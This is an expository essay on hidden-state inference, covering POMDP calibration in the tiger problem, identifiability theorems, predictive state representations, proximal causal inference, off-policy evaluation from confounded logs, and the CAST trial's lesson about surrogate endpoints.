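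Before any growl, opening either door has an expected reward of (10 − 100) ÷ 2 = −45. After one growl from the left, the agent believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is there, and the expected reward for opening the right-hand door is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two growls from the left, the probability is 0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and the expected reward for opening the right-hand door is about +6.7.

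Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best long-run policy is to listen until one side has had two more growls than the other, then open the opposite door. Two consecutive growls agree 74.5% of the time, so the agent listens 2.7 times on average and earns a net reward of about 4 for each door it opens. With two steps left, the agent should always listen first, even if it is almost certain where the tiger is, because opening a door moves the tiger and leaves the agent nothing useful to do with its last step.

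### An agent that trusts its hearing too much

Suppose the walls are thicker than the agent's designer thought, so listening is right only 60% of the time, but the agent still assumes 85%. The table gives the correct belief for each accuracy and the value of opening the door that seems safe.

| Lead in growls | Belief if accuracy is 0.85 | Value of opening | Belief if accuracy is 0.6 | Value of opening |
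| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | 0.60 | −34 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 | 0.69 | −24 |
| 3 | 0.99 | +9.4 | 0.77 | −15 |
| 6 | over 0.99 | +10 | 0.92 | +1.1 |

When one side is ahead by two, the agent opens a door, expecting a value of +6.7. The correct belief is 0.69, which gives a true value of about −24. Including the penalty for listening, the agent expects to gain 4 per tiger but loses about 28. Its calculations are correct, and its best guess about the tiger is the same as if it had assumed the right accuracy. Its only error is in its confidence, which the decision to open a door depends on. Even an agent that knows its accuracy should wait for a larger lead when that accuracy is lower. Kaelbling and colleagues found that at an accuracy of 0.65, the agent should wait for a lead of five.

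So the method depends on an accurate observation function, and Kaelbling and colleagues leave the problem of acquiring one to other work. The obvious way is to calibrate it by putting the tiger behind a known door and counting how often listening gives the right answer, as an instrument maker puts a thermometer in melting ice. The agent could also check its hearing against its rewards, since it would meet the tiger 31% of the time instead of the 3% it expected. Both methods require finding out the hidden state at least occasionally, which is impossible in many problems.

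### What growls alone can reveal

The agent can count how often two growls in a row agree without seeing the tiger. If listening is right with probability q, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 74.5% for q = 0.85 and 52% for q = 0.6. If the agent assumed 0.85 and the true value is 0.6, a hundred pairs would be enough for it to discover that its hearing is much worse than it assumed.

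An agreement rate of 52% fits q = 0.4 equally well, however. If growls echoed so that they usually seemed to come from the wrong side, they would agree with each other just as often. The agent can't tell from growls alone whether a growl on the left means that the tiger is on the left. And it only got as far as two candidates by assuming that the tiger is equally often on either side and that its hearing is equally good on both. Without those assumptions, models that disagree about much more can fit the same pairs:

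| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tiger is on the left | 50% | 64% |
| Listening is right when the tiger is on the left | 85% | 76.25% |
| Listening is right when the tiger is on the right | 85% | 96.67% |
| Two growls, both from the left | 37.25% | 37.25% |
| Two growls, both from the right | 37.25% | 37.25% |
| Three growls, all from the left | 30.9% | 28.4% |
| Three growls, all from the right | 30.9% | 33.4% |
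| Value of opening the left door after two growls from the right | +6.7 | −0.7 |

These two models imply opposite decisions about whether to open the door. Pairs of growls can't distinguish them, however many we collect, but runs of three growls can.

This is a case of a general theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal, which Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, extended to many other models. Suppose each case belongs to one of r hidden classes, and there are three measurements of it, called views. The views must be conditionally independent, which means that once the class is known, one view provides no further information about the others. For each view, make a table with one row per class that lists the probability of each result. Let I be the largest number such that any I rows of the table are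 linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). If the values for the three views satisfy

I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2

then the distribution of the three views together fixes the size of every class and every entry in the tables, except for the names of the classes. For two classes and three growls, each I is 2 as long as the growls depend on the class at all, and 2 + 2 + 2 is exactly the required 6. If one of the views were unrelated to the class, its I would be 1 and the condition would fail. Two views are never enough by themselves.

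The theorem requires the number of classes in advance, and counting unknowns can be misleading. Allman and colleagues cite a model with three classes and four yes-or-no measurements, in which infinitely many settings of the unknowns fit the same data. The model has 14 unknowns and the data supply 15 independent numbers, but the possible distributions have only 13 dimensions. Five yes-or-no measurements would avoid this problem for almost all settings.

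### Names and meanings of the hidden states

Statisticians call the freedom to rename the classes label swapping. Allman and colleagues regard it as harmless for most practical purposes. It doesn't affect predictions of the next growl, but an agent choosing which door to open has to know which label belongs to which state. To work that out, the agent needs one piece of outside knowledge, such as the fact that its hearing is right more often than wrong, or the result of opening a single door.

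Even if the agent named the classes correctly, it would still have to assume that they are states of the target. Suppose the growls come from a tiger in the zoo next door, and the wind carries them to the same side of the corridor, left or right, for a whole evening. Three growls on the same evening are then conditionally independent given the wind, so Kruskal's theorem applies. The agent recovers the two classes and the accuracy of its hearing without error, but the classes are wind directions. The theorem guarantees only that the agent finds a hidden variable that explains the correlation between its observations. As with the sunlit thermometer, whether that variable is the target depends on what causes the observations.

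### Limited data and states that look alike

These results assume unlimited data. With finite data, a model can predict observations well and still be wrong about the hidden states. Suppose the agent has about 600 pairs of growls, enough to estimate the agreement rate as 52%, give or take 2 points. An agreement rate of 50% corresponds to an accuracy of 0.5, and one of 54% to an accuracy of 0.64. The agent can predict how often growls agree to within a few points, but it cannot tell whether its hearing is fairly useful or completely useless.

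Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, study this problem for POMDPs in general. They note that a model can fit the data nearly as well as the true model and still have inaccurate transition and observation functions. They prove a bound on the error in these functions, up to relabeling of the states. The bound depends on how strongly the observations differ between states, how often the agent tried each action, and how quickly the system moves through its states.

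Their result also covers models with more hidden states than possible observations, where the standard guarantees for one large family of methods fail. For example, suppose that on some nights there is no tiger and the agent hears only random noises, half from each side. A single noise can't distinguish such a night from one when a tiger is equally likely to be on either side, because the noise is equally likely to come from the left or the right in both cases. Longer sequences can, because noises from a tiger tend to come from the same side.

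A hidden state that changes over time can also be identifiable. In a hidden Markov model, which is a POMDP without a choice of actions, the past and the future are independent once the present state is known. Allman and colleagues therefore treat the observations before, at and after a given moment as three views of the state at that moment. With five hidden states and two possible observations, nine consecutive observations are enough to identify the model. With three possible observations, five are enough.

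This holds "generically", meaning that someone who chose the probabilities at random would never hit an exception. Allman and colleagues conclude that exceptions are no obstacle to data analysis, which is reasonable for bacteria or survey answers but less so for machines, which often have states that look exactly alike by design. In *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026) want robots to work out hidden mechanisms such as locks by trying things. They construct two POMDPs that differ in how look-alike states lead to one another, but give the same probabilities for all future observations, whatever the agent does. An agent that learns only from its sequence of actions and observations cannot tell which of the two it is in. It can at best learn how groups of look-alike states lead to one another.

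### Predictions in place of hidden states

In *Predictive Representations of State* (2001), Littman, Sutton and Singh complained that existing algorithms for learning POMDPs worked only if they started from values that were already approximately right. They suggested doing without hidden states and describing the state of a system entirely by predictions about things the agent can observe.

A predictive state representation (PSR) is built from "tests", which are sequences of actions and observations such as "listen, hear left, listen, hear left". The prediction for a test is the probability of its observations if the agent takes its actions. A PSR lists the predictions for a few selected tests, from which one can calculate the prediction for every other test. The agent updates the list after each step, as it would a belief.

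Littman and colleagues use a system with five positions in a row. One action, "float", moves the system one position left or right at random. The other, "reset", sends it to the right-hand end. The observation is always 0, except that a reset gives 1 if the system is already at the right-hand end. Immediately after a reset, another reset is certain to give 1. The probability falls to 0.5 after one or two floats, to 0.375 after three or four, and eventually to 0.2. Remembering a fixed number of recent observations is not enough to predict this probability exactly, because the last reset may have happened earlier. A POMDP can make exact predictions with five hidden positions, and a PSR can make them with five tests, such as "reset, observe 0" and "float, observe 0, reset, observe 0". After a float, the new prediction for the first of these tests is the old prediction for the second.

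Littman and colleagues prove that a PSR whose calculations are weighted sums needs at most as many tests as there are states in the smallest POMDP for the same system. Some of the weights can be negative, so they cannot be probabilities of hidden states.

In the tiger problem, a PSR can track the probability p that the next growl comes from the left. If b is the belief that the tiger is on the left and the accuracy is 0.85, then p = 0.15 + 0.7b. After two growls from the left, b is 0.97 and p is 0.83. If the accuracy is really 0.6, p is only 0.54. An agent that learned its predictions from experience would get this right without estimating the accuracy, and would avoid the overconfidence of an agent that assumed 0.85. But it would not have a probability for the tiger's location, because converting p into b requires the accuracy, which the observation function specifies.

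Whether this is a real loss depends on what the agent can observe. If the agent observes its rewards, then "open the right-hand door, receive 10" is a test like any other, and the agent can choose well from predictions alone. The model still contains anything an experiment could reveal. But Shaw and colleagues point out that if somebody gives the agent a new goal defined in terms of a hidden state, the agent has to learn a new PSR, because the old one doesn't contain that state.

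Shaw and colleagues also show how to recover some of the missing information. A PSR contains the POMDP's transition and observation probabilities in an unknown coordinate system, which can be worked out from the PSR itself under certain conditions. The tiger problem meets these conditions. When the agent hears a growl from the left, it updates its PSR with a matrix whose eigenvalues are 0.85 and 0.15 in any coordinate system. These are the probabilities of hearing that growl in the two hidden states. The choice of which state to label "tiger on the left" is again arbitrary.

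When the target is a hidden state that nobody will ever observe, no test can replace it. A PSR for a core of sea-floor mud might accurately predict the oxygen isotopes in the next shell, but it would contain no temperatures. To estimate a temperature, a researcher would still need Epstein's equation and an estimate of the ancient water's isotopic composition.

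## An unmeasured cause recovered from two proxies

In the tiger problem, the agent has to estimate the hidden state because it determines which door is safe. In other problems, a hidden variable can matter only because it distorts a comparison between other things. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit, 2020) gives the example of a doctor who tends to prescribe a drug to her wealthier patients because they can afford it. Wealthier patients also tend to recover better whatever they take. Someone who estimated the drug's effect from her medical records, without information about wealth, would overestimate it because wealth is an unmeasured confounder.

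Epidemiologists have long detected this bias with negative controls, such as outcomes the drug cannot affect. For example, if a heart drug appears to prevent broken arms, the people who take it probably differ from those who don't. According to *Regression-Based Proximal Causal Inference* (2024), methods that use negative controls to remove the bias, rather than just detect it, are recent. These methods, called proximal causal inference, need two proxies for the confounder and can recover the drug's effect without estimating anyone's wealth.

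### Adjusting for a stand-in

Suppose half the patients are wealthy (U = 1) and the rest are not (U = 0). The doctor gives the drug (A = 1) to 80% of the wealthy patients and 20% of the others. Each patient ends up with a recovery score:

Y = 2U + A + noise

The noise averages zero, so on average the drug adds 1 point and wealth adds 2. The noise is also large enough that nobody can infer a patient's wealth from the score.

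The records also contain two proxies for wealth. W is 1 if the patient had a good diet before treatment, which was true of 90% of wealthy patients and 20% of the others. Z is 1 if the patient has private insurance, which is true of 80% of wealthy patients and 30% of the others. Among patients of equal wealth, the drug, diet and insurance are unrelated to one another.

The treated patients average 2.6 and the untreated 0.4, so the drug appears to add 2.2 points. The usual remedy is to compare treated and untreated patients with the same value of the confounder, then average the differences over the whole population. Adjusting for wealth this way would give exactly 1. Adjusting for diet instead gives estimates of 1.84 points among patients with a good diet and 1.61 among the rest, or about 1.73 on average. Most of the bias remains because patients with the same diet still differ in wealth.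 Among those with a good diet, 95% of the treated patients are wealthy, compared with only 53% of the untreated.

Comparing patients who match on both diet and insurance gives about 1.59. That is closer to 1 but still wrong, and adding more patients would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

### The bridge function

In proximal inference, the two proxies have different roles, which depend on two independence conditions. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and | means "given".

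- Z ⊥ Y | U, A. For someone who knows a patient's wealth and treatment, the insurance provides no further information about recovery.
- W ⊥ (A, Z) | U. For someone who knows a patient's wealth, the treatment and insurance provide no further information about diet.

Insurance may affect who gets the drug, and diet may affect recovery, so statisticians call Z the treatment-inducing proxy and W the outcome-inducing proxy. *Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification* (2025) notes that Z or W may be a cause of U rather than an effect of it. The method also requires that U account for all the confounding, and that patients at every level of wealth have some chance of each treatment.

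The next step is to look for a bridge function h(W, A), which satisfies

E[Y | Z, A] = E[h(W, A) | Z, A]

where E is an average. So among patients with the same insurance and treatment, h has to have the same average as the recovery score. Wealth doesn't appear in the equation, and the records supply everything else:

| Drug (A) | Insurance (Z) | Average recovery (Y) | Share with a good diet (W = 1) |
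| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.133 | 24.7% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.800 | 48.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 2.067 | 57.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.829 | 84.0% |

Among untreated patients, those with insurance score 0.667 higher than those without, and their share with a good diet is 0.233 higher. Insurance affects neither recovery nor diet, so both gaps come from the same source, which is that insured patients are more often wealthy. A difference in wealth that raises the share with a good diet by 1 would therefore raise recovery by 0.667 ÷ 0.233 = 2.857. The treated patients give the same ratio. Solving for the constants gives

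h(W, A) = −0.571 + 2.857W + A

Across all patients, 55% have a good diet, so h averages 1 if nobody takes the drug and 2 if everybody does. The effect is 1, which is correct.

The same ratio also gives the error in the raw comparison. A good diet is 42 percentage points more common among the treated (76% against 34%). Multiplying 0.42 by 2.857 shows that the difference in wealth behind that gap accounts for 1.2 points of recovery. Subtracting 1.2 from the raw difference of 2.2 leaves 1.

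### Why wealth drops out

The bridge equation only requires h to match the outcome on average within each insurance group. To give the right effect, h has to match it at each level of wealth. Write g(U) for the average of Y − h(W, a) among patients of wealth U who received treatment a. Insurance provides no further information about Y or W once wealth and treatment are fixed, so the bridge equation amounts to E[g(U) | Z, A = a] = 0 for every value of Z. For the untreated, who are wealthy in 40% of cases with insurance and 6.7% without, this means

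0.4 × g(1) + 0.6 × g(0) = 0

0.067 × g(1) + 0.933 × g(0) = 0

The only solution is g(1) = g(0) = 0, so h matches the outcome at each level of wealth. *Proximal Survival Analysis to Handle Dependent Right Censoring* (2022) states the general requirement, called the completeness condition: for each treatment a, E[g(U) | Z, A = a] = 0 for all Z only if g(U) = 0. This means Z must vary with U enough to reveal any mismatch that depends on U. When U has two values, it is enough that the share of wealthy patients differs between the insurance groups. W must also vary with U, or no bridge function would exist.

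Diet is unrelated to treatment among patients of equal wealth, so averaging h(W, a) over the whole population gives the average recovery if everyone received treatment a.

Kuroki and Pearl (2014), in *Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference*, had already shown how to recover effects from proxies, sometimes with help from an external study. Their approach requires working out how the proxy varies with the hidden cause. In this example, if a separate survey had found that 90% of wealthy people and 20% of others have a good diet, diet alone would be enough to correct the comparison. Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, proved that two proxies can identify the effect even when the data don't determine this relationship.

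In the drug example, suppose the hidden variable is slightly different from wealth, and the shares with a good diet are 88% and 22% instead of 90% and 20%. If the model allows insurance to affect treatment and diet to affect recovery, it fits the records exactly as well as the original. No number of patients could show which model is right, but the drug's effect is 1 in both. Kruskal's theorem needs three views to recover the hidden classes, but two are enough here because the target is only an average over those classes.

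This also means h is not a prediction for any patient. An untreated patient with a poor diet has an h of −0.571, although neither wealthy patients nor other patients average below zero. *Decision-Aware Proximal Bridge Learning for Optimal Treatment Selection* (2026) points out that only the average of h over W has a causal meaning.

A mirror-image method uses Z to reweight patients. Its "treatment bridge" gives treated patients without insurance a weight of 7.25 and treated patients with insurance a weight of −0.25, and the weighted average is again the correct 2. *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (2020) describes estimators that combine both bridges and remain unbiased in large samples if either one is modelled correctly. In *Density Ratio-Free Doubly Robust Proxy Causal Learning* (2025), a method based on the treatment bridge did better than methods based on h when W was the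 more informative proxy. *Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies* (2026) goes beyond averages by using a separate outcome bridge for each threshold, which gives the share of patients who would score below that threshold under each treatment.

### Conditions that the records cannot check

Each treatment group in the example provides two equations for two unknowns, so there is an exact solution even if the independence conditions are false. Suppose insured patients also get better nursing, which adds 0.3 to their scores. The bridge equation still has a solution, but the estimated effect falls from 1 to 0.58. Suppose instead that the staff recorded diet after treatment, and the drug had improved patients' appetites enough to raise the share with a good diet by 5 percentage points. The estimate would then be 0.86. An analyst could not detect either problem from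 the averages that the method uses.

A more detailed proxy can partly check the assumptions. If Z distinguished three kinds of insurance, the model would give three equations for the same two unknowns, and a contradiction between them would show that some assumption was wrong. Even if the equations agreed, the assumptions could still be wrong in ways that preserved the agreement, just as Regnault's air thermometers could all have shared an error.

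Completeness can also be only partly checked. Diet varies with insurance within each treatment group, so the proxies must have something in common, but the records cannot establish that the proxies cover everything that confounds the comparison. Suppose doctors also favour patients who have family at home to look after them, and this care helps those patients recover. If neither insurance nor diet varies with family support, the method will not correct the resulting bias.

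*Proximal Causal Inference for Hidden Outcomes* (Guo, Ghassami and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar condition and describes it as flexible. When the proxies are continuous and have more dimensions than the hidden variable, any distribution that violates the condition is arbitrarily close to distributions that satisfy it. Exact violations therefore look like rare exceptions, and no finite dataset could establish one, because a distribution that satisfies the condition would fit almost equally well.

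A near-violation also makes the estimate sensitive to small errors. Suppose 52% of wealthy patients and 48% of the others have insurance. The ratio 2.857 then comes from dividing a recovery gap of 0.051 by 0.018. An error of 0.02 in the recovery gap would change the ratio to almost 4. If the treated group had the same ratio, the estimated effect would change to 0.53. In the original example, the same error would change the estimate only to 0.96.

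When only one proxy is available, or the two carry too little information, Miao and colleagues give a test for whether the treatment has any effect. *Automating the Selection of Proxy Variables of Unmeasured Confounders* (2024) studies how to select valid proxies from data, including cases with several confounders and proxies that affect the outcome. Such methods reduce the guesswork but require their own assumptions. The argument that insurance doesn't affect recovery usually has to come from knowledge of hospitals rather than from the dataset.

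### Logs left by someone who knew more

The same bias appears when a learning system studies records of someone else's decisions. Suppose a zookeeper who can usually see the tiger opens the safe door 95% of the time. For each opening, a log records the two growls that came before it, the door he chose, and the reward. When he opened the left door, the reward averaged 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. An agent that read the log might conclude that opening the left door without listening is worth 4.5. Its true value is −45. The logged average is higher because the keeper opened that door mostly when the tiger was behind the other one.

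The two growls can serve as proxies for the tiger's position. The table covers the occasions when the keeper opened the left door.

| First growl | Average reward | Second growl from the left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From the left | −15.3 | 31.1% |
| From the right | 9.0 | 15.6% |

The reward falls by 24.3 as the share of second growls from the left rises by 0.154, a ratio of −157. In the whole log, half of the second growls come from the left. The value of opening the left door regardless is therefore 9.0 − 157 × (0.5 − 0.156), which is −45. The calculation does not use the accuracy of the agent's hearing or how often the keeper was right.

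In reinforcement learning, off-policy evaluation means estimating how well one policy (the evaluation policy) would do from data collected under another (the behaviour policy). A common method is importance sampling, which gives more weight to logged cases where the evaluation policy would have been more likely than the behaviour policy to take the same action. The right weights depend on how likely the keeper was to choose that door given the tiger's location, which the log doesn't record.

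Tennenholtz and colleagues use a six-state POMDP to show that importance sampling based only on the observations can make a much worse policy appear slightly better. For one choice of rewards, the behaviour policy is worth 0.59 and the evaluation policy 0.12, but importance sampling estimates the evaluation policy's value at 0.62.

They also proved what they believe is the first result showing how to evaluate a policy correctly from such logs in a POMDP. A researcher ordinarily has to find two suitable proxies, but a process that unfolds over time can supply them. Past and future observations are independent given the present state, so observations from successive steps can serve as Z and W. There must be at least as many possible observations as hidden states, and each observation must carry enough information about the next. With two states and two observations, it is enough that today's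 observation depends on yesterday's after every action. This condition involves only observable quantities, so a researcher can check it using the log. The condition fails if the state is drawn independently at each step. For example, the tiger moves after every opening, so growls from the previous round would be useless.

In *Proximal Reinforcement Learning*, Bennett and Kallus (2023) connected this result to bridge functions by treating a sequence of decisions as a nested series of proximal problems. At each step, the hidden state is U, the current observation can be W and the previous one Z. The outcome at that step includes the estimated value of everything that follows.

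This choice of proxies works only for policies that depend on the current observation alone. To evaluate a policy that also uses the last few observations, Z has to come from further back, where it is usually less informative about the present. This is a serious restriction because the best policy in a POMDP generally depends on the belief, which summarises the whole history. Bennett and Kallus offer an alternative for data with two independent sensors, in which the evaluation policy can use everything except one sensor's readings, which are set aside as Z.

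### A test on simulated sepsis patients

Bennett and Kallus tested their method on a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A patient's state consists of heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen, glucose and whether the patient has diabetes. At each of three steps, the doctor decides whether to use antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure, and a ventilator. Rewards range from −10 to 1, depending on how many of the patient's measurements are in a safe range and whether treatment has stopped.

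The simulated doctors knew the full state. They chose the best treatment 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. For a quarter of the patients, the log showed "not diabetic" whether or not they had diabetes. Bennett and Kallus derived a new policy from 10,000 logged patients as if these records were complete. They then drew 50 more logs of the same size and used each to estimate the new policy's value. In the simulator, the true values are −1.80 for the doctors and −2.28 for the new policy.

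| Method | Estimated value of the new policy (± one standard deviation) | How often it correctly ranked the new policy below the doctors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat the records as the full state | −1.26 ± 0.05 | 0% |
| Proximal method, automatic settings | −2.46 ± 0.18 | 100% |
| Proximal method, best fixed settings | −2.37 ± 0.60 | 82% |

The standard method's estimates were precise but wrong every time, and a hospital that relied on them would have replaced its doctors' policy with a worse one. The proximal method ranked the policies correctly, but it needed an automatic procedure that tries 81 settings, discards any estimate outside the range of observed rewards and takes the median of the rest. Bennett and Kallus devised this procedure after their earlier experiments produced some wildly wrong estimates.

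The experiment also falls outside one of the paper's guarantees, which is that a full set of bridge functions exists if, among other conditions, there are at least as many possible observations as states. The simulator has 1,440 possible observations and 2,880 states. A suitable bridge may still exist for these particular rewards, but the good result is evidence about this simulator and doesn't follow from the theorem.

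Tennenholtz and colleagues ran a similar test with ten million simulated trajectories of four steps each. The hidden variables were the doctor's mood and how well the patient looked to her, and the proxies represented something like the tone of her notes. They varied how strongly the hidden variables influenced treatment and reward, from 0 to 1. In a typical environment, importance sampling wrongly rated the new policy as better once the influence exceeded 0.3, while the proxy method stayed accurate. They also searched for environments where the proxy method had no clear advantage. In one, the observations carried so little information that the proxy method's estimates became erratic. In another, importance sampling happened to be unbiased.

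### Extensions to planning, imitation and hidden outcomes

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses proxies to learn a model of the environment from logs, so that an agent can plan with it. The method corrects the rewards for the hidden context but not the transitions, which remain averages over the contexts in which the expert chose each action. In the drug example, such a model would predict treated patients' progress from a group that is mostly wealthy. Its predictions may therefore still be wrong for an agent that chooses differently from the expert.

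Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, study systems that copy an expert without seeing rewards. A driver brakes according to her speed and how slippery the road seems to her, but the log contains only noisy signs of the road's grip, such as wheel slip. A system that learns to brake in response to wheel slip may fail on a car with a differently calibrated sensor. Bo and Ghassami instead aim for the action the expert would most often take if someone set the current speed, with the road's grip varying as it does in the population. They infer this action from the log, using the noisy signs as proxies. Changing only the sensor doesn't alter this target, but the resulting policy also ignores the sensor, so at a given speed it brakes the same way on ice as on a dry road.

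Guo and colleagues consider the case where the outcome itself is hidden, as when doctors have only imperfect tests of whether a patient has recovered. Their approach requires three proxies that are independent given the true outcome, the treatment and the recorded confounders. As in Kruskal's theorem, the proxies recover the hidden values but not which value is which. A researcher could label them by knowing, for example, that a test's average score rises with true recovery.

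### Is a POMDP already a causal model?

If proximal inference works inside a POMDP, the POMDP may already be a causal model. Tennenholtz and colleagues remark that they could equally have written their paper in causal terms. The formal case for treating a POMDP as causal is strong when an agent learns from its own actions. A conditional probability such as P(reward | action, observation) can differ from its causal counterpart, P(reward | do(action), observation), if some unobserved variable affects both the action and the reward. Schulte and Poupart argue that this cannot happen to an agent that learns online, because it has access to everything that led it to act. In their example, an athlete decides whether to shoot. Her health affects both her decision and her chance of scoring, but she knows her health and can take it into account. A coach who learns only from recordings of her games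 can't do this because the recordings don't include her health.

The argument requires the agent to record whatever influenced its choices. If it acts on its whole history but learns from a log that contains only the latest observation, it has the same problem with its own past choices that the coach had.

Records of other people's decisions need a different causal graph from the usual POMDP, where the agent's action depends on the hidden state only through observations. In the doctor's records, an arrow runs directly from the patient's wealth to the treatment. An observer who sees that a patient received the drug should therefore raise the probability that the patient is wealthy from 50% to 80%, while one who instead gives the drug to a randomly chosen patient should leave it at 50%. The transition function gives the effect of the treatment correctly in both cases, but an estimate of it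 from the records will be wrong if it leaves out wealth.

A POMDP also describes only interventions that are among the agent's actions. For example, a POMDP of the sunlit thermometer could predict every reading without showing what a radiator would do. The modeller could add an action for the radiator, but would already have to know its effects.

Questions asked in hindsight require even more. After missing a shot, the athlete may wonder whether a pass would have worked. The miss is evidence about conditions at that moment, such as how well the goalkeeper was playing. Schulte and Poupart show that ordinary conditional probabilities cannot generally answer such questions, even for an agent that learns online. Bareinboim and colleagues place these questions on a separate level, which they call imagining, above seeing and doing.

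So a POMDP is a causal model of what its agent can do, provided its transition and observation functions are right. *Planning Under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) defines a causal POMDP, which divides the state into variables, each with its own causes and transition probabilities. For a delivery robot, these variables might include ground friction and visibility. If the robot moves to a place with icy ground, the modeller can represent the change as an intervention on friction and leave everything else unchanged.

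When the robot doesn't know what has changed, it keeps a joint belief over the state s and the change σ. After action a and observation o, the update is the familiar one with σ included:

b′(s′, σ) = O(s′, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′; σ) b(s, σ) ÷ P(o | a, b)

Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that the value of the best plan over a finite number of steps remains a piecewise linear and convex function of this belief. Standard planning algorithms for POMDPs rely on this property. An ordinary POMDP could do the same calculation with σ as part of the hidden state, just as the observer of the thermometer added the match. But the causal version lets the modeller build the list of possible changes one mechanism at a time, without specifying a new transition function for the whole world for each change.

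Even this structure may leave the change unidentifiable. In an example from Ceriscioli and Mohan, someone alters a fair coin so that it comes up heads 75% of the time. The alteration may turn half of the tails into heads, or it may turn all the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails. Further tosses of this coin cannot distinguish the two possibilities, and the difference doesn't matter for predicting this coin. But if the same alteration were applied to a coin that originally came up heads 90% of the time, that coin would come up heads 95% of the time in the first case and 55% in the second.

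## Heart drugs judged by a surrogate endpoint

The calculation with diet and insurance worked because the records showed how well each patient recovered. In many drug trials, the outcome that matters is death or disability, which can take years to appear, so researchers often judge a treatment by a surrogate endpoint. *Resolving paradoxes involving surrogate end points* (Baker, Izmirlian and Kipnis, 2005) defines this as an indicator of a biological process that researchers can obtain sooner, more cheaply or less invasively than the true endpoint, and that they use to draw conclusions about a treatment's effect on the true endpoint. *Biomarkers and surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Fleming and Powers, 2012) contrasts such indirect measures with direct measures of how patients feel, function and survive.

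A surrogate can save a lot of time. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for HER2-positive early breast cancer. It takes about 13 years for 20% of these patients to die, but only about 6 years for 20% to die or have the cancer return. A trial that uses the second measure could finish in about half the time.

But such a trial shows only that the treatment changes the surrogate. To conclude that patients will live longer, researchers must also make an assumption about how the surrogate is linked to survival. In the 1980s, many cardiologists made that assumption about irregular heartbeats, and a large trial showed they were wrong.

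### Premature beats after a heart attack

After a heart attack, the heart's main pumping chambers, the ventricles, sometimes contract too early. Many patients don't notice these premature beats, but a portable recorder called a Holter monitor can count them over a day.

Lester, Moss and colleagues (1983), in *Risk Stratification and Survival after Myocardial Infarction*, studied 866 patients, most of whom wore a monitor before leaving hospital. Ten or more premature beats an hour predicted death even after adjustment for other risk factors, such as how well the heart pumped. *Which postinfarction ventricular arrhythmias should be treated?* reported that patients with that many premature beats were 2.6 times as likely to die within a year as patients with fewer. It also noted that drugs could control about 90% of these arrhythmias.

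Mukharji, Rude and colleagues (1984), in *Risk factors for sudden death after acute myocardial infarction*, followed 533 patients after a heart attack. Sudden death was 11 times as common in those with both frequent premature beats and a weak heart as in those with neither. When the team reclassified 280 survivors six months after the attack, the two factors no longer predicted sudden death, but only 1.4% of patients died suddenly after that point, so there were few deaths to predict.

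A premature heartbeat could plausibly set off a fatal arrhythmia. According to Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, doctors often treated these beats with drugs. There was no direct evidence that this saved lives. Beta-blockers did reduce deaths, but they affect the heart in many ways besides suppressing premature beats. No trial of another antiarrhythmic drug had shown a significant benefit, and most of those trials were small.

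### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) set up the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to settle the matter. A pilot study of 500 patients had shown that such a trial was feasible, and in June 1987, 27 centres began enrolling patients for the full trial, planning to randomise 4,400. NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* lists the entry requirements as at least six premature beats an hour, few or no symptoms from them, and a heart that pumped out a reduced share of its blood with each beat.

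Before randomisation, every patient went through a trial period on encainide, flecainide or moricizine. Patients could continue only if they tolerated a drug and it cut their premature beats by at least 80% and their short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to the drug or to a placebo, without telling patients or doctors which. So, judged by the surrogate, the drugs had already worked in everyone who entered the comparison.

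By 30 March 1989, 2,309 patients had started the trial period and 1,727 of them had responded and entered the randomised comparison. The *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results after an average of ten months. Of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, 56 had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. In April the investigators stopped both drugs. Pink Sheet's *FDA CARDIO-RENAL ADVISORY COMMITTEE WILL REVIEW CAST STUDY* reports that the manufacturers changed the labels that month to restrict the drugs to life-threatening arrhythmias.

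NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. That is 8.3% against 3.5%, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Echt and colleagues broke the deaths down by cause:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
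| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The largest excess was in deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor watching for side effects would have had little warning. The investigators could not identify the mechanism. *Can antiarrhythmic drugs survive survival trials* (Pratt, Waldo and Camm, 1998) lists toxicity and the potential to cause arrhythmias among the limitations of most such drugs.

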